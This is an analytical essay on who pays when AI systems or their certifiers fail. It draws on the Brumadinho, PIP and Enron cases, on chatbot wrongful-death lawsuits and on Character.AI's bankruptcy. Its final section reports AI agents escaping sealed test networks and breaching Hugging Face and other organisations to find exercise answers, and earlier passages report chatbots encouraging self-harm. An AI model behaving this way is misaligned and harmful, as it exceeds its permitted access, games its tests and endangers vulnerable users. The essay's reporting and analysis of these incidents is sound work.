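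A fall in launches is not necessarily bad. If the missing devices would have injured many patients, liability has done what Weil and Shavell want and stopped activities whose harm exceeds their benefits. The suppliers' departure is stronger evidence of waste, because it also affected implant makers whose products may have been sound. Neither study's count of patents or products can show whether patients were better off overall.

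### What carries over to AI accidents

The studies of parent companies and bankers are good evidence that people take less care when they have less to lose. This probably applies to common AI harms such as fraud or damaged computers, where managers can see what a failure cost a competitor and adjust. It is harder to apply to catastrophes, because a developer considering a 2% chance of an unprecedented disaster has no earlier cases to learn from. Companies facing Superfund liability had many, since its priority list contains more than 1,300 sites. Ball's worry that managers avoid thinking about extreme costs is much more plausible when there is no precedent.

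Akey and Appel found that the ruling had its largest effects on companies that were already close to being unable to pay. A developer with $50 billion is in the same position when facing a $400 billion accident, however healthy its accounts look. It already has the protection that the Supreme Court gave to parent companies. Making a rich parent company liable could help, but only if the parent could influence the developer's testing.

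Evidence from Gujarat suggests that rechecking some audits can make verifiers careful with far less money at risk. The hypothetical verifier needs $500 million at risk before liability gives it a reason to carry out a $5 million check. Suppose instead that an independent team rechecks one audit in five and can always tell whether the verifier did the work. A verifier that skips the check has a 20% chance of being caught, so a penalty of $25 million is enough, and the verifier can pay that out of its $100 million. If a recheck also costs $5 million, rechecking adds an average of $1 million per audit.

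The penalty can be so much smaller because nobody has to wait for an accident. But rechecking an AI audit may tell us less than rechecking a factory. Gujarat's engineers measured the same pollutants at the same pipe. A second team of AI evaluators can repeat a test of whether a model helps people write malware, but if the test is poor, both teams will miss the danger. Rechecks would be good at exposing work a verifier never did, but much worse at exposing a danger nobody knows how to test for.

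Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and a regulator that could close plants. AI has few frontier developers and few organisations able to examine their models, so a developer might get the same verifier again even if someone else chose the verifier. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business takes time, as it surely would with an AI company.

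Liability is probably more likely to drive away verifiers than developers. A frontier developer earns most of its money from its models, so it cannot abandon them as easily as DuPont abandoned implants. A university laboratory or consulting firm that evaluates models for modest fees could more easily give up the work. Accounting firms could recover some of their insurance costs from clients that had to have an audit, but an AI evaluator has less room to raise its prices if its clients can do without it.

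The implant law suggests one answer, which is to protect the evaluator and leave the developer liable. Victims of a catastrophe would lose very little, because the evaluator could pay only a tiny part of what they were owed. But protection would remove the evaluator's financial reason to be careful, so it would make sense only with something like Gujarat's rechecks and penalties for skipped work.

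## Past disasters in which a certifier or auditor had approved

A dam in Brazil, a French maker of breast implants and the energy company Enron all had a verifier's approval when they failed. The aftermath is good evidence of who pays when a verifier is wrong. We can learn little from these cases about whether certification works, because they leave out the certified dams, implants and accounts that never failed.

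Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 dams would collapse without certification, and that certification prevents 9 of those collapses. Anyone who studied only the remaining collapse would find that a verifier had approved the dam, and might conclude that certification was useless. Famous disasters also attract more lawyers and political pressure than ordinary failures, so victims of smaller failures may receive less compensation.

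### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron-ore mine near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho. The mud killed 272 people, counting two unborn children, and polluted the Paraopeba river. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron-ore producers.

Four months before the Brumadinho dam collapsed, the Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared it stable. Mine owners must give Brazil's mining regulator such a declaration twice a year and must stop operating any dam that lacks one, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). TÜV SÜD's client therefore could not keep operating the dam without an approval, which gave TÜV SÜD a power that AI evaluators mostly lack.

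TÜV SÜD based its certificate on a safety factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is a structure's strength divided by the load on it, so a dam at 1 is on the point of failing. The victims say that TÜV SÜD used a weaker standard than Brazilian law and international practice required. They also cite internal messages from May 2018. Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports that in these messages, employees allegedly worried that Vale would take its business elsewhere if they refused to certify its dams.

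Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais allege that TÜV SÜD's staff knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale, and that other certifiers had already pointed out risks. If they are right, a more thorough inspection would not have helped, because the verifier already knew about the instability and lacked a strong enough reason to act on it. TÜV SÜD denies this. In a statement quoted in Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), it says that the dam was stable when its engineers signed, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problem.

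Vale has paid by far the most. In February 2021 it agreed to a settlement with the state and public prosecutors worth about 37.7 billion reais, then roughly $7 billion. The settlement covers most of the harm to the region as a whole, but individuals have to claim separately. Samora and Araujo report in *Vale settles $630m in cases related to Brumadinho disaster* that about 13,000 people had settled with Vale within roughly three years of the collapse, for a total of $630 million. Vale's annual report for 2025 also lists a settlement of 299 million reais with labour unions, covering all the workers who died. Vale still had $1.9 billion set aside for Brumadinho at the end of that year.

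The settlement has not ended the dispute over what Vale owes. It included 4.4 billion reais for monthly payments to residents, which ended in October 2025 (The Rio Times, *Brazil Court Revives Aid for Dam Victims*, 2026). A state court then ordered Vale to deposit 133 million reais (about $22.5 million) a month for new emergency aid under a law passed in 2023. Vale objects that the settlement had already fixed its obligations and that a 2023 law cannot apply to a 2019 disaster. In October 2026 a judge in one of Brazil's top courts stopped residents from drawing on the deposits, and on 19 November the president of the Supreme Federal Court let them resume until the state courts decide the underlying lawsuits. The aid reaches more than 160,000 people, so the outcome will determine whether a large cost falls on Vale's shareholders or on the public.

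### The claims against TÜV SÜD

In Munich, 1,456 survivors and relatives of the dead, together with two municipalities, are suing TÜV SÜD's German parent company for more than €600 million, just under a tenth of Vale's settlement with the state. The case began in 2019. The court is applying Brazilian law under German procedure. It started hearing evidence from three TÜV SÜD engineers on 2 December 2026, and Último Segundo expects no decision until 2027.

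One of the main obstacles for the victims is the legal separation between parent and subsidiary. TÜV SÜD says the parent took no part in issuing the declarations. The subsidiary is unlikely to have €600 million, while the whole group has annual revenue of more than €3 billion. The Munich court's ruling on the parent's role may therefore decide whether the victims can collect, as well as who was at fault.

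The other obstacle is causation. TÜV SÜD argues that nobody has conclusively shown that its certificate caused the collapse. The victims reply that if TÜV SÜD had refused to sign, Vale would have had to restrict operations, and people downstream would have been warned or left the area. Because the law required a certificate, this argument is much stronger than it would be after a voluntary AI evaluation.

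Criminal cases are moving slowly too. Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide since 2019 but had not charged anyone by 1 December 2026, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR). ECCHR, which supported the original complaint, warns that the time limit expires in January 2029. In Brazil, federal prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in 2023 and brought environmental charges against both companies. Hearings started in February 2026, and Vale expects them to finish in May 2027.

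### Vale's shareholders

Investors also lost money. Vale's shares fell by more than 8% on the day of the collapse, 18% three days later and more than 6% on 6 February 2019, when the Wall Street Journal reported that inspectors had warned Vale about the dam, according to *Vale S.A. Securities Class Action*, a page by Kaplan Fox, the law firm representing investors in an American lawsuit. In a press release listed by NYU, the US Securities and Exchange Commission put the fall in Vale's market value at more than $4 billion. That figure is probably much too low for the whole company, which was worth roughly $75 billion before the collapse.

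The SEC sued Vale in April 2022. It alleged that Vale's sustainability reports had misled investors by assuring them that all its dams were certified as stable, while the dam had failed to meet international safety standards for years. Vale settled for $55.9 million, including a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest (SEC, *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges*, 2023). Vale did not admit or deny the claims, and the SEC agreed not to oppose the dismissal of its allegations that Vale had acted with fraudulent or reckless intent.

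Shareholders' lawsuits have taken longer. In March 2026 an American judge refused to break up the class action, which covers people who bought Vale's securities between October 2016 and February 2019. On the same day he dismissed part of a separate suit by investors who had left the class, according to Mondaq. A month later the judge excluded the entire model used by the class's damages expert. Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm defending Vale, says the ruling should stop experts from assuming that a share was overpriced by the maximum amount from the first day and counting the whole later fall in its price as damages.

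In the example of the invented developer, someone who bought 1% of the careless company for $495 million overpaid by $5 million, but would lose the full $495 million in an accident. If a court awards only the overpayment, an investor who wins the case recovers about 1% of the loss and bears the rest. This is reasonable as a remedy for deception, since an honest company's shareholders would also have faced a risk of disaster.

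In Brazil, investors have brought four cases against Vale in arbitration, a private alternative to court. In three of them, investors claim a total of 8.7 billion reais before interest, and in the fourth they give no figure. Vale rejects all the claims and says the proceedings are at an early stage. Nearly eight years after the collapse, shareholders have received no compensation from either the American class action or the arbitrations.

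### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants to about 300,000 women around the world. European law required an outside body to approve the design of such implants and the maker's quality system, meaning its procedures for producing them consistently. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier separate from TÜV SÜD. The design file described a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel that it mixed itself.

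TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and told PIP in advance each time. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records, where it might have noticed that the company was buying far too little of the approved gel. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

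PIP went into liquidation the same month. A French court later sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison, but this did not compensate the women. PIP's liability insurance covered only operations in France. When a German patient challenged this limit, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU discrimination law did not forbid it. French public health insurance offered to pay for removing the implants, so taxpayers and other insured people bore part of the cost. Shareholders in PIP's US-traded parent company, Heritage Worldwide, also lost their investment. They had little prospect of recovering anything from the bankrupt group, and the major European cases concerned patients, distributors and health insurers.

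The manufacturer was bankrupt, so the certifier became the obvious company to sue. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that it should have inspected the factory without warning, tested implants and looked at the delivery records. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to do any of these things, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not meet the legal requirements. The Court also ruled that whether patients could sue a certifier that breached its duties depended on national law.

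Schmitt then lost in Germany's highest civil court. But in 2020 the same court ruled in a health insurer's case that the European rules were meant to protect patients, so a certifier that broke them could owe damages. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine what TÜV Rheinland had done.

French courts have gone back and forth:

- In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to some 1,600 women and several distributors.
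- An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015.
- In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €60 million to about 20,000 women in a second case, or €3,000 each as a first instalment.
- In October 2018 France's highest civil court overturned the 2015 decision and sent the first case to an appeal court in Paris.
- In May 2021 the Paris court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, in a case that by then involved about 2,700 women, though it rejected some of their claims.

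Disputes about who qualified and for how much continued after that.

The Schmitt ruling and the French decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Court of Justice described the minimum that every certifier had to do, while the French judges asked whether there had been enough warning signs in PIP's case to require more. A court could similarly ask why an AI evaluator did not examine training records after seeing something odd in its tests, even if its contract did not require it to.

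A medical-device regulation that the EU adopted in 2017 now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. These are much the same checks that Schmitt had said were missing. They would probably have made PIP's fraud far harder to hide, and they do not depend on victims winning a lawsuit many years later.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

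Enron was an American energy-trading company whose shares peaked at about $90 in August 2000. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, repeatedly gave its accounts a clean audit opinion. Enron used partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer, to keep debts and losses out of those accounts. In November 2001 it admitted it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

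Andersen had seen signs of trouble at Enron. In February 2001 its senior partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about its aggressive accounting and the possibility that fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's transactions, and the firm took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. As at Brumadinho, the people who saw the danger worked for a firm that wanted to keep the client.

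Nearly all the direct losses were financial. Enron's unsecured creditors eventually recovered about half of what they were owed. Shareholders, who ranked behind them, received nothing from the bankrupt company and lost almost all the money they had invested. They included thousands of employees who had put their retirement savings into Enron's shares.

Enron's investors did better by suing the businesses that had worked with the company. A class action led by the University of California recovered about $7.2 billion before legal fees. Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, which were accused of helping Enron disguise its debts, paid $6.6 billion of that. Arthur Andersen paid $72.5 million, about 1% of the total. Its international umbrella organisation had settled separately for $32 million. Enron's outside directors contributed $168 million. They paid $13 million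 of that themselves, and insurance covered the rest.

The Enron settlements largely avoided the circularity that Coffee criticises, because the money came from the shareholders of banks and their insurers. This was possible only because wealthy companies had taken part in the transactions. Other banks refused to settle and escaped liability after an appeal court ruled in 2007 that the investors could not sue them as a class. If an AI developer misled investors without a bank's help, the investors would have far fewer parties to sue.

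Andersen's small share reflects how little money it had left more than how much it was to blame. In early 2002 it reportedly offered around $750 million to settle claims over Enron. Federal prosecutors then charged it with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents, and clients began to leave. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it gave up auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had no business left to revive. If the $750 million offer was genuine, the firm's collapse cost the victims most of what they might have collected from it. Thousands of Andersen employees who had never worked on Enron also lost their jobs, and large companies were left with four major auditors.

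### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine or bar them. Auditors can no longer sell most consulting services to companies they audit, and the partner in charge must change every five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor. Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts.

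Congress mostly chose to have auditors' work inspected before investors lost money. Its changes do not make auditors liable to more people or require them to hold enough money to pay for a large failure. The inspections resemble the rechecks in Gujarat, but the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor.

There is some evidence that the inspections help. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed American inspections and some in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The comparison includes companies whose accounts never caused a scandal, so it avoids the problem of studying only disasters, but the two groups of countries may differ in other ways.

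### Who lost and who paid

The verifier's share of the compensation varied with how much the other liable parties could pay. Vale could pay for an enormous disaster, so TÜV SÜD has remained a secondary target. PIP could not pay, so women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, which had failed to notice PIP's fraud. Andersen might have paid hundreds of millions of dollars, but it collapsed first. A wealthy AI developer facing claims it can afford would resemble Vale. A small company selling an adapted model could more easily end up like PIP, and its evaluator might be the only solvent business to sue.

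| Party | Brumadinho | PIP | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 272 deaths, and lasting damage along the river | About 300,000 women received PIP implants, most with unapproved gel | Employees lost jobs and savings |
| Company | 37.7 billion reais to the state and region, plus individual settlements | Went bankrupt and left most claims unpaid | Went bankrupt and repaid about half of its unsecured debts |
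| Verifier | Faces a claim for over €600 million, with no ruling yet | €60 million in first instalments ordered in 2017, with further claims since | $72.5 million, plus $32 million from its umbrella organisation |
| Investors' losses | Over $4 billion by the SEC's count, probably far more | Their whole investment | Almost their whole investment |
| Investors' recoveries | Nothing yet from the class action or arbitrations | No major recovery | About $7.2 billion before legal fees |
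| Other payers | Vale paid the SEC $55.9 million | Public health insurance paid for removals | Three banks paid $6.6 billion of the investors' recovery |

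## Lawsuits by people harmed by AI products

Families who sue chatbot companies over a death have to prove that a conversation led to it. Causation is harder to prove in these cases than in the Brumadinho dam disaster, where nobody doubts that mud from the dam killed the people below it.

Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, brought one of the first of these cases. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for creating and chatting with virtual characters. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company behind the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had recently rehired both founders. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Garcia accused the company of lacking proper safeguards and of responding inadequately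 when her son began writing about self-harm. Moments before he died, a chatbot sent him messages encouraging him to "come home" to it.

The claims in the Character.AI cases included negligence, product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Fortune (2026). A wrongful-death claim lets close relatives sue over a death, but they must still prove an underlying wrong. To prove negligence, Garcia had to show that the company owed her son a duty of care and caused his death by failing to take reasonable care. To prove product liability, she had to show that the app was a product and that its defective design or inadequate warnings caused his death.

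### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California rejected a product liability claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose wild mushrooms to eat. The court held that the information in a book is not a product, but it accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because pilots use them much like a compass.

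A chatbot resembles both a product and a work of expression. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of Garcia's case to continue. She allowed product liability claims about the design of the Character.AI app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

This line is hard to draw for a language model, because the developer's training shapes what the model tends to write. If a company trains a model to be agreeable and it then agrees with a suicidal teenager, the teenager's family would argue that this was a design defect, while the company would argue that it was expression.

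Judge Conway was ruling on a request to dismiss the case, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and decided only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Other judges do not have to follow her ruling. Some US senators want to settle the question with a federal law that would classify AI systems as products.

JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes a law professor, John McGinnis, who opposes strict liability in these cases. He argues that courts cannot weigh all its consequences, and that it could discourage AI systems whose less visible benefits outweigh their harm. The worry is reasonable for a rule that ignores how careful a company was, but it applies less to claims about a bad design or a missing warning, since many states let the company defend a design by citing its benefits.

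### Free speech and Section 230

Character.AI asked Judge Conway to dismiss the whole case, arguing that the First Amendment protects "speech allegedly resulting in suicide", as Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* reports. Earlier rulings supported this argument. In 1988, for example, a California appeal court rejected a claim against the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Osbourne's music.

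Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Even if a higher court rules that chatbot output is speech, a claim about missing age checks might survive, since it does not depend on what the chatbot wrote.

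Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of somebody else's content, so a person defamed in a Facebook post usually has to sue whoever wrote it. A chatbot company has a weaker case for this protection, because its own model composes the replies and the law does not cover content that a company helped to create. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Character.AI did not use Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, but OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has listed it among its defences in another suit.

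### Foreseeability and the user's own act

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods of suicide, including the one he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

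They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. Proof of this would be strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. A chatbot company may have warning signs about a particular user on its own servers, whereas Osbourne's record company knew nothing about the young man listening to his songs.

Causation is probably the harder element. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions for some defendants, such as hospitals and jails that have the person in custody. In another 1988 case, California's Supreme Court ruled that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to those pastors. The Raines could reply that the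 pastors, unlike ChatGPT, did not explain how to carry out a suicide.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 and blamed Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. It said that its terms forbid people under 18 to use the service without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In California, the Raines can establish causation by showing that a defect in ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, even if it was not the only cause. A jury can still reduce the damages for his own share of the blame.

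Some victims never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of Adams's estate is suing OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions and convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Like the dentist whose computer the escaped worm damaged, Adams had agreed to no terms of service and could not have protected herself by using the product more carefully. But her estate has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen a danger to people around its users.

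Soelberg's estate brought a separate suit in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit because of the case in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to harm himself is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged him to harm his mother.

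Bad medical advice may be easier to connect to a death, because the user did not mean to die. Sam Nelson, aged 19, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents say ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects (CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In both cases the families can compare the advice with what a doctor or pharmacist would have said.

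Nelson's parents also rely on a California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defense that their chatbot caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that its product did not cause the death, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that the user was partly to blame. The parents' lawyers made the law sound broader than this when they wrote that a defendant is liable for harm by its product however "independent, willful, spiteful, uncontrolled" the product may be.

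### Settlements, pending cases and state lawsuits

In January 2026, before Garcia's case reached a jury, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with her and with the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not publish the terms, and Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings.

The settlement spared the families years of appeals, but it also meant that no appeals court would review Judge Conway's ruling. In the economic models, liability makes a company more careful because it can estimate what it would have to pay. Other developers still do not know what such a death would cost them, and they can learn little about that from a secret settlement.

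The lawsuits may have made chatbots safer. In autumn 2025 Character.AI said it would stop letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. Both companies were also facing bad publicity and new legislation, so it is hard to know how much the threat of damages contributed.

By April 2026 the suit over Suzanne Adams's death had been consolidated with a dozen others against OpenAI in California's state courts. The Raines' case is probably in the same group. None of these cases appears to have gone to trial by early December 2026. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

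State governments have also begun to sue. Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes this as the first case by a state over harm from a chatbot. Pennsylvania sued the company in May after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Florida is suing OpenAI and Altman.

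A state that sues under its consumer-protection law can usually win penalties without proving that a chatbot caused anyone's death, which is the hardest part of the families' own lawsuits. But the penalties normally go to the state, and if the company runs short of money, the state and the families compete for the same funds.

### A lawsuit to stop development

In November 2026 four nonprofit groups, led by the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Unlike the families, they want to prevent harm that has not happened yet. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups accuse the companies of knowingly creating technology that poses catastrophic risks, and want to block them from developing more AI models.

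An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Courts can sometimes grant one before any harm occurs, if the harm is likely and money could not make up for it afterwards. The judgment-proof problem helps the nonprofits here, because a developer with $50 billion could not fully compensate the victims of a $400 billion accident, and damages would therefore be a poor remedy. An injunction also works the same way whether the defendant is rich or poor.

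The other requirements are much harder to meet. The nonprofits must have a legal right to bring the case, which usually requires more than facing the same danger as everyone else. They must also persuade a judge that the danger is likely enough to justify stopping a whole line of research. The judge would then have to define which work must stop, effectively doing a regulator's job without a regulator's staff. An order against five companies would not bind their competitors, including those abroad.

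The groups cite statements by the companies' own leaders. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested there was a 25% chance that AI development would lead to disastrous outcomes. Such statements make it hard for a company to claim that it could not have foreseen a catastrophe. But they are weak evidence that any particular model is dangerous, because they are guesses about AI in general. If courts gave them much weight, executives would have a reason to stop making them, and the public and investors would know less about the risks.

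### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle with the five families. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and the sale of its assets. The company estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to Mint, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

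Character.AI attributed its bankruptcy to legal expenses and the high price of computing power and AI specialists (CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*). Its income from advertising and subscriptions was far below its running costs, so it might have failed even without injury claims. But the litigation also made the company harder to rescue. According to *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026), a Russian report on the case, court documents show that lawsuits and regulatory risks had put off potential buyers and investors.

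The Walt Disney Company offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology. Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* reports that Disney insisted on making the deal through the bankruptcy court, citing Character.AI's shrinking cash and growing legal risks. Outside bankruptcy, a court may decide that a company that takes over another's staff and technology has also taken on its liabilities, whereas a bankruptcy judge can approve a sale that leaves those liabilities with the seller. The draft order states that the deal is not a merger and that Character.AI remains responsible for the lawsuits.

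By the time of the sale process, Disney had hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is nine times what it offered for the licence. The $180 million pays for future work, so not all of it is value taken from creditors. But the attorneys general of 41 states objected that the hiring had made the company less attractive to other bidders. Much of an AI company's value lies in its employees, whom creditors cannot seize or sell. In the judgment-proof model, the money available for claims is fixed, but a company like Character.AI can lose much of it in a few weeks when its staff leave.

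In August 2024 Google agreed to license Character.AI's technology and hired its founders and about a fifth of its staff. Early reports put the fee at $2 billion, and later ones put the deal at $2.7 billion. ChannelNews' *Google mise 2,7 milliards de dollars sur Character.AI* reports that Character.AI used part of the money to buy out its investors. Those investors got their money six months after Sewell Setzer died and two months before his mother sued.

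| Money | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's deal, 2024 | $2.7 billion | Character.AI, which used part of it to buy out investors |
| Disney's expected pay over three years | $180 million | 66 former employees |
| Planned sale of the app and business | $24.7 million in cash | The bankrupt company, for its creditors |
| Planned licence to Disney | $20 million | The bankrupt company, for its creditors |

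Limited liability would have protected these investors even if they had kept their shares, though the shares would probably now be worthless. Even under Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal to make shareholders pay, these investors might have owed nothing. Unless Character.AI's managers already expected lawsuits in August 2024, whoever owned the shares later would have had to pay.

Creditors can sometimes recover money that a company paid its shareholders when it could not afford to. Federal bankruptcy law reaches back two years, which is slightly too short for the 2024 payments, but many state laws allow four. The creditors would have to show that the payments left Character.AI insolvent or with too little capital to run its business. This looks difficult because, according to Capital Brief, Dominic Perella, then the company's interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that the deal had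 left enough money for another 18 months.

In October 2026 CNA still described the five families' settlements as preliminary, and it is unclear whether the families had been paid. Any family still owed money by Character.AI ranks behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, as does any state that wins a penalty. The bankruptcy filing also halts most private lawsuits against the company. States can usually continue to enforce their safety laws against it, but they have to collect any money through the bankruptcy.

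A family can normally still pursue other defendants, and Google is the only one that could easily pay very large damages. Judge Conway had let Garcia's claims against Google continue on the theory that Google supplied part of the product and knowingly helped Character.AI. Google has said it never had a role in designing or managing the startup's model. Google became more important to the victims as Character.AI ran out of money, just as TÜV Rheinland did after PIP failed.

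On 2 December Character.AI announced plans to sell its app and business to Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, for $24.7 million in cash. The buyer will not get the accounts or data of users under 18, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Together with Disney's licence, the sale would bring in $44.7 million before bankruptcy costs, or between 45% and 89% of the company's listed liabilities. That range is probably too optimistic for the injured, because nobody has yet valued many of their claims. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages for the Florida crash was $42.6 million, so a single verdict of that size would use up almost all the proceeds.

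The sale was not final in early December. In November, the states had asked the court to reject the Disney deal, arguing that Disney had secured it before the bankruptcy began. The unsecured creditors' committee has subpoenaed Karandeep Anand, who ran Character.AI before becoming Disney's chief technology officer (Zigterman (2026), in *Disney CTO Subpoenaed As Character.AI Sale Hearing Looms*). The judge allowed the sale process to go ahead but did not approve the releases that would have protected Disney and the former employees from legal claims. He may consider the releases separately. On 3 December, the states and a court-appointed privacy watchdog asked him to postpone the 7 December final hearing by a week (Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

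## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who bore the costs

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has much better evidence of causation than the families suing chatbot companies. It has a log of more than 17,000 actions by the AI agents that broke into its servers in July 2026, and OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own. Yet Hugging Face chose not to sue, and neither company appears to have published what the breach cost.

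In 2026, AI agents broke into several outside organisations while developers or verifiers were testing or training the agents. Nobody appears to have published the cost of any of the breaches below, and there are no reports that any victim received compensation.

| Victim | Oversight step that failed | Who found the breach | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI resumed testing after several warnings | Hugging Face | Agents took credentials, private code and some internal data |
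| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | Nobody checked that the test network was offline | Anthropic, up to three months later | Models took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | The same | Irregular told Google in late July, about two months later | None, according to Google |
| At least one outside organisation (Meta's model) | The same | Not published | Not published |
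| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI missed the breach, then delayed reporting it | OpenAI, about two months later | An agent saw non-public statistics |

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on hacking exercises, with some safeguards switched off, in a network that was supposed to be sealed. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software on that network, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the exercises. OpenAI says in its technical report that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

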